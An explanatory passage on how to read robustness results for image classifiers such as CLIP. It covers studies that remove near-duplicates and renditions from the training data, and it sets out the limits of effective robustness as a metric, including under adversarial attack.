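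Near-copies of the test images in CLIP's training data explain little of its robustness. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet training image was. CLIP lost only a little accuracy when retrained on the remaining images.

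The remaining pictures still included millions of other drawings and paintings, and a sketch of one dog can help a network recognise a sketch of another. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and built a training set of 57 million photographs (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). The table compares CLIP models trained on equal numbers of pictures, with average accuracy in percent on test sets that the researchers cleaned the same way.

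| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when they were left out of training. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A stayed about the same, so training on renditions explains CLIP's advantage on drawings and paintings but not on unusual photographs. Training on sketches is a good solution for a developer who only wants a network that recognises sketches. But because CLIP was trained on renditions, its ImageNet-R score doesn't measure how well it handles a kind of change that was absent from its training data.

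### High scores with low clean accuracy

Effective robustness can't replace a comparison with a vanilla model's clean accuracy. Two of the ResNet-50s that Taori and colleagues tested have the same effective robustness, +1.35 points, but one has 81.2% clean accuracy and the other, trained to resist pixel changes, has 47.9%. The network trained on blurred images has an effective robustness of +1.30 points but only 31.9% clean accuracy. Because vanilla models do worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, this network can't have scored much above 33% on ImageNetV2, about half of what an ordinary ResNet-50 scores.

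The composite-attack network of Hsiung and colleagues would probably score well on this measure too. Rotation lowered the accuracy of their ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 68.2%, which multiplies its odds of a correct answer by 0.67. Applying the same factor to the robust network's 60.0% clean accuracy gives an expected accuracy of 50.3% on rotated pictures. The robust network scored 56.5%, which is 6.2 points higher than expected but still below the ordinary network's 68.2%. This estimate is rough because it draws the curve from a single vanilla model, and a proper one would require running the attack on dozens.

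Under a strong pixel attack, effective robustness equals ordinary robust accuracy, because standard models score close to zero whatever their clean accuracy and the curve is flat at zero. A high score on natural changes does not protect a model from such an attack. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), WiSE-FT raised a mid-sized CLIP model's clean accuracy from 81.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to 82.5%, and its average accuracy on ImageNetV2, sketches and renditions from 60.4% to 66.6%. The zero-shot, fine-tuned and WiSE-FT versions all scored 0.00% under an adversarial attack on ImageNet.
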